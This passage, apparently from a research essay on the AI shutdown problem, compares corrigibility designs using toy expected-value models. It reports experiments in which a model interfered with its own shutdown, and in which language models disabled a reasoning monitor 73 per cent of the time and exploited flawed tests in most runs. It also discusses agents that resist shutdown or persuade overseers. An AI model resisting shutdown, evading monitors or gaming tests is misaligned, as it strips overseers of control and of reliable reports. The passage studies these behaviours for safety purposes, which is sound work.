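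Overseer error also brings back the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose the agent could avoid shutdown and find out for itself whether its plan is good, at a loss of c. Its expected value would be 9 − c, so it would resist shutdown whenever c is below 14e. A perfect overseer removes this incentive, because the agent has nothing to gain from a second source of information.

Elliot Nelson's contest entry could do even better if the rules also let overseers repair the agent's beliefs after a shutdown. The repaired agent would earn 10 in the remaining tenth of cases, which would raise the total from 9 to 10, less any loss from delay.

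#### The agent need not maximise expected utility

If entrants may assume neither a correct goal nor a correct prior, but may design agents with any kind of preferences, Thornley's POST design wins. This is because a neutral agent won't give anything up to change how long it runs, whatever its task goal is. As Clark points out, this approach doesn't need the agent to be uncertain about its objective.

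The main question, which Thorstad raised, is how much useful work such an agent loses. The averages for the 2024 grid in section 8 give a t of 1/6. With the same loss, the agent in the invented case would be worth 7.5, which is above 4.

The worst case depends on how many lengths the agent chooses between. With two equally likely lengths, it can lose at most half its useful work, leaving 4.5, which still beats the unstoppable agent. With three, it can lose up to two-thirds, leaving 3. The real loss may be smaller, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

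Benavoli and colleagues' design also becomes eligible, since it gives up continuity. It loses because its agent may talk the overseer out of giving the order (see section 7), in which case the design is worth 4.

#### Nobody may assume that the design can be installed

Most of the proposals that won under the earlier assumptions lose under these. Constrained optimisation, causal indifference and Nayebi's ranked goals all describe what an agent should maximise, but they don't show that training produces such an agent.

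POST wins narrowly, because of Cullen and colleagues' tests on trained neural networks. Qwen interfered with its shutdown with probability 0.62 before training and 0.30 afterwards. If an agent in the invented case interfered as often, and interference always worked, training would raise its value from 5.9 to 7.5. If the trained model always gave its most likely answer, it would interfere about 1 per cent of the time, and its value would be about 8.95. These figures only illustrate the scale of the effect.

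Hudson comes second. In one of his grid experiments, an agent earns a reward for picking any fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggers an update that gives it the goal of avoiding unripe fruit. His transformation came closest to the intended behaviour. An agent given a large reward for accepting updates did about as well overall, but it often ignored ripe fruit beside it to go and get updated.

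He also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 per cent. They still cheated in 92 per cent of runs, so accepting shutdown did not make them behave well otherwise.

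That result would be worth more than Qwen's in the invented case, but it came from a prompt, and the experiments measured different things.

### How assumptions interact

So far, the chance of a wrong goal has been a single number under each set of rules. Suppose instead that the 10 per cent chance of failure is made up of 5 per cent of cases in which the agent has the wrong goal and another 5 per cent in which it has a false belief about the world. Either fault leads to the loss of 50. Granting an assumption turns the cases it covers into successes.

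| What the rules let entrants assume | Unstoppable agent | Perfect shutdown | Value of the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| The goal is right | 7 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| The world model is right | 7 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Either assumption alone leaves the overseer with a good reason to want a button, but together they make the button redundant. A judge who checked an entry's assumptions one by one would miss this, because each would pass the first test from section 2, which is whether the overseer would still need a button.

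The conditions for value learning contain a similar pair of assumptions. Carey and Everitt assume both that the agent learns the overseer's preferences exactly and that it knows everything the overseer has observed. An agent that knows only the preferences can learn from a press of the shutdown button about something the overseer saw, and one that knows only the observations can learn what the overseer wants. An agent that knows both can work out whether the overseer would want it to stop, so it learns nothing new when a rational overseer presses the button.

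Other assumptions are useful only in combination. Clark notes that nobody can infer both a person's goals and their rationality from behaviour without assumptions about how the two relate. Suppose an overseer has stopped one plan in ten. If a tenth of the plans were bad and the overseer never errs, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 4. If every plan was good and the overseer errs a tenth of the time, waiting is still worth 9, but acting is worth 10. The record of button presses fits both explanations, and nobody saw what the stopped plans would have done. So an entrant who assumes that the agent will learn the overseer's goals from button presses must also assume something about how often the overseer errs.

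Some assumptions contradict each other. Wängberg and colleagues list, as one alternative to value learning, an agent that cannot learn that it might be shut down and so has no reason to resist. An entrant can't combine this design with the assumption that the agent has a complete and correct world model, because such a model includes the shutdown button.

A design can also fail through a combination of faults that it would tolerate separately. An agent that loses 40 per cent of its useful work but has a perfect overseer is worth 5.4, and one that loses no work but has an overseer who errs 20 per cent of the time is worth 6.2. Both beat the unstoppable agent's 4. With both faults, the agent is worth 9 × 0.6 × 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = 3.32, so the overseer would do better with the unstoppable agent. An entrant who tests each fault separately could miss this failure.
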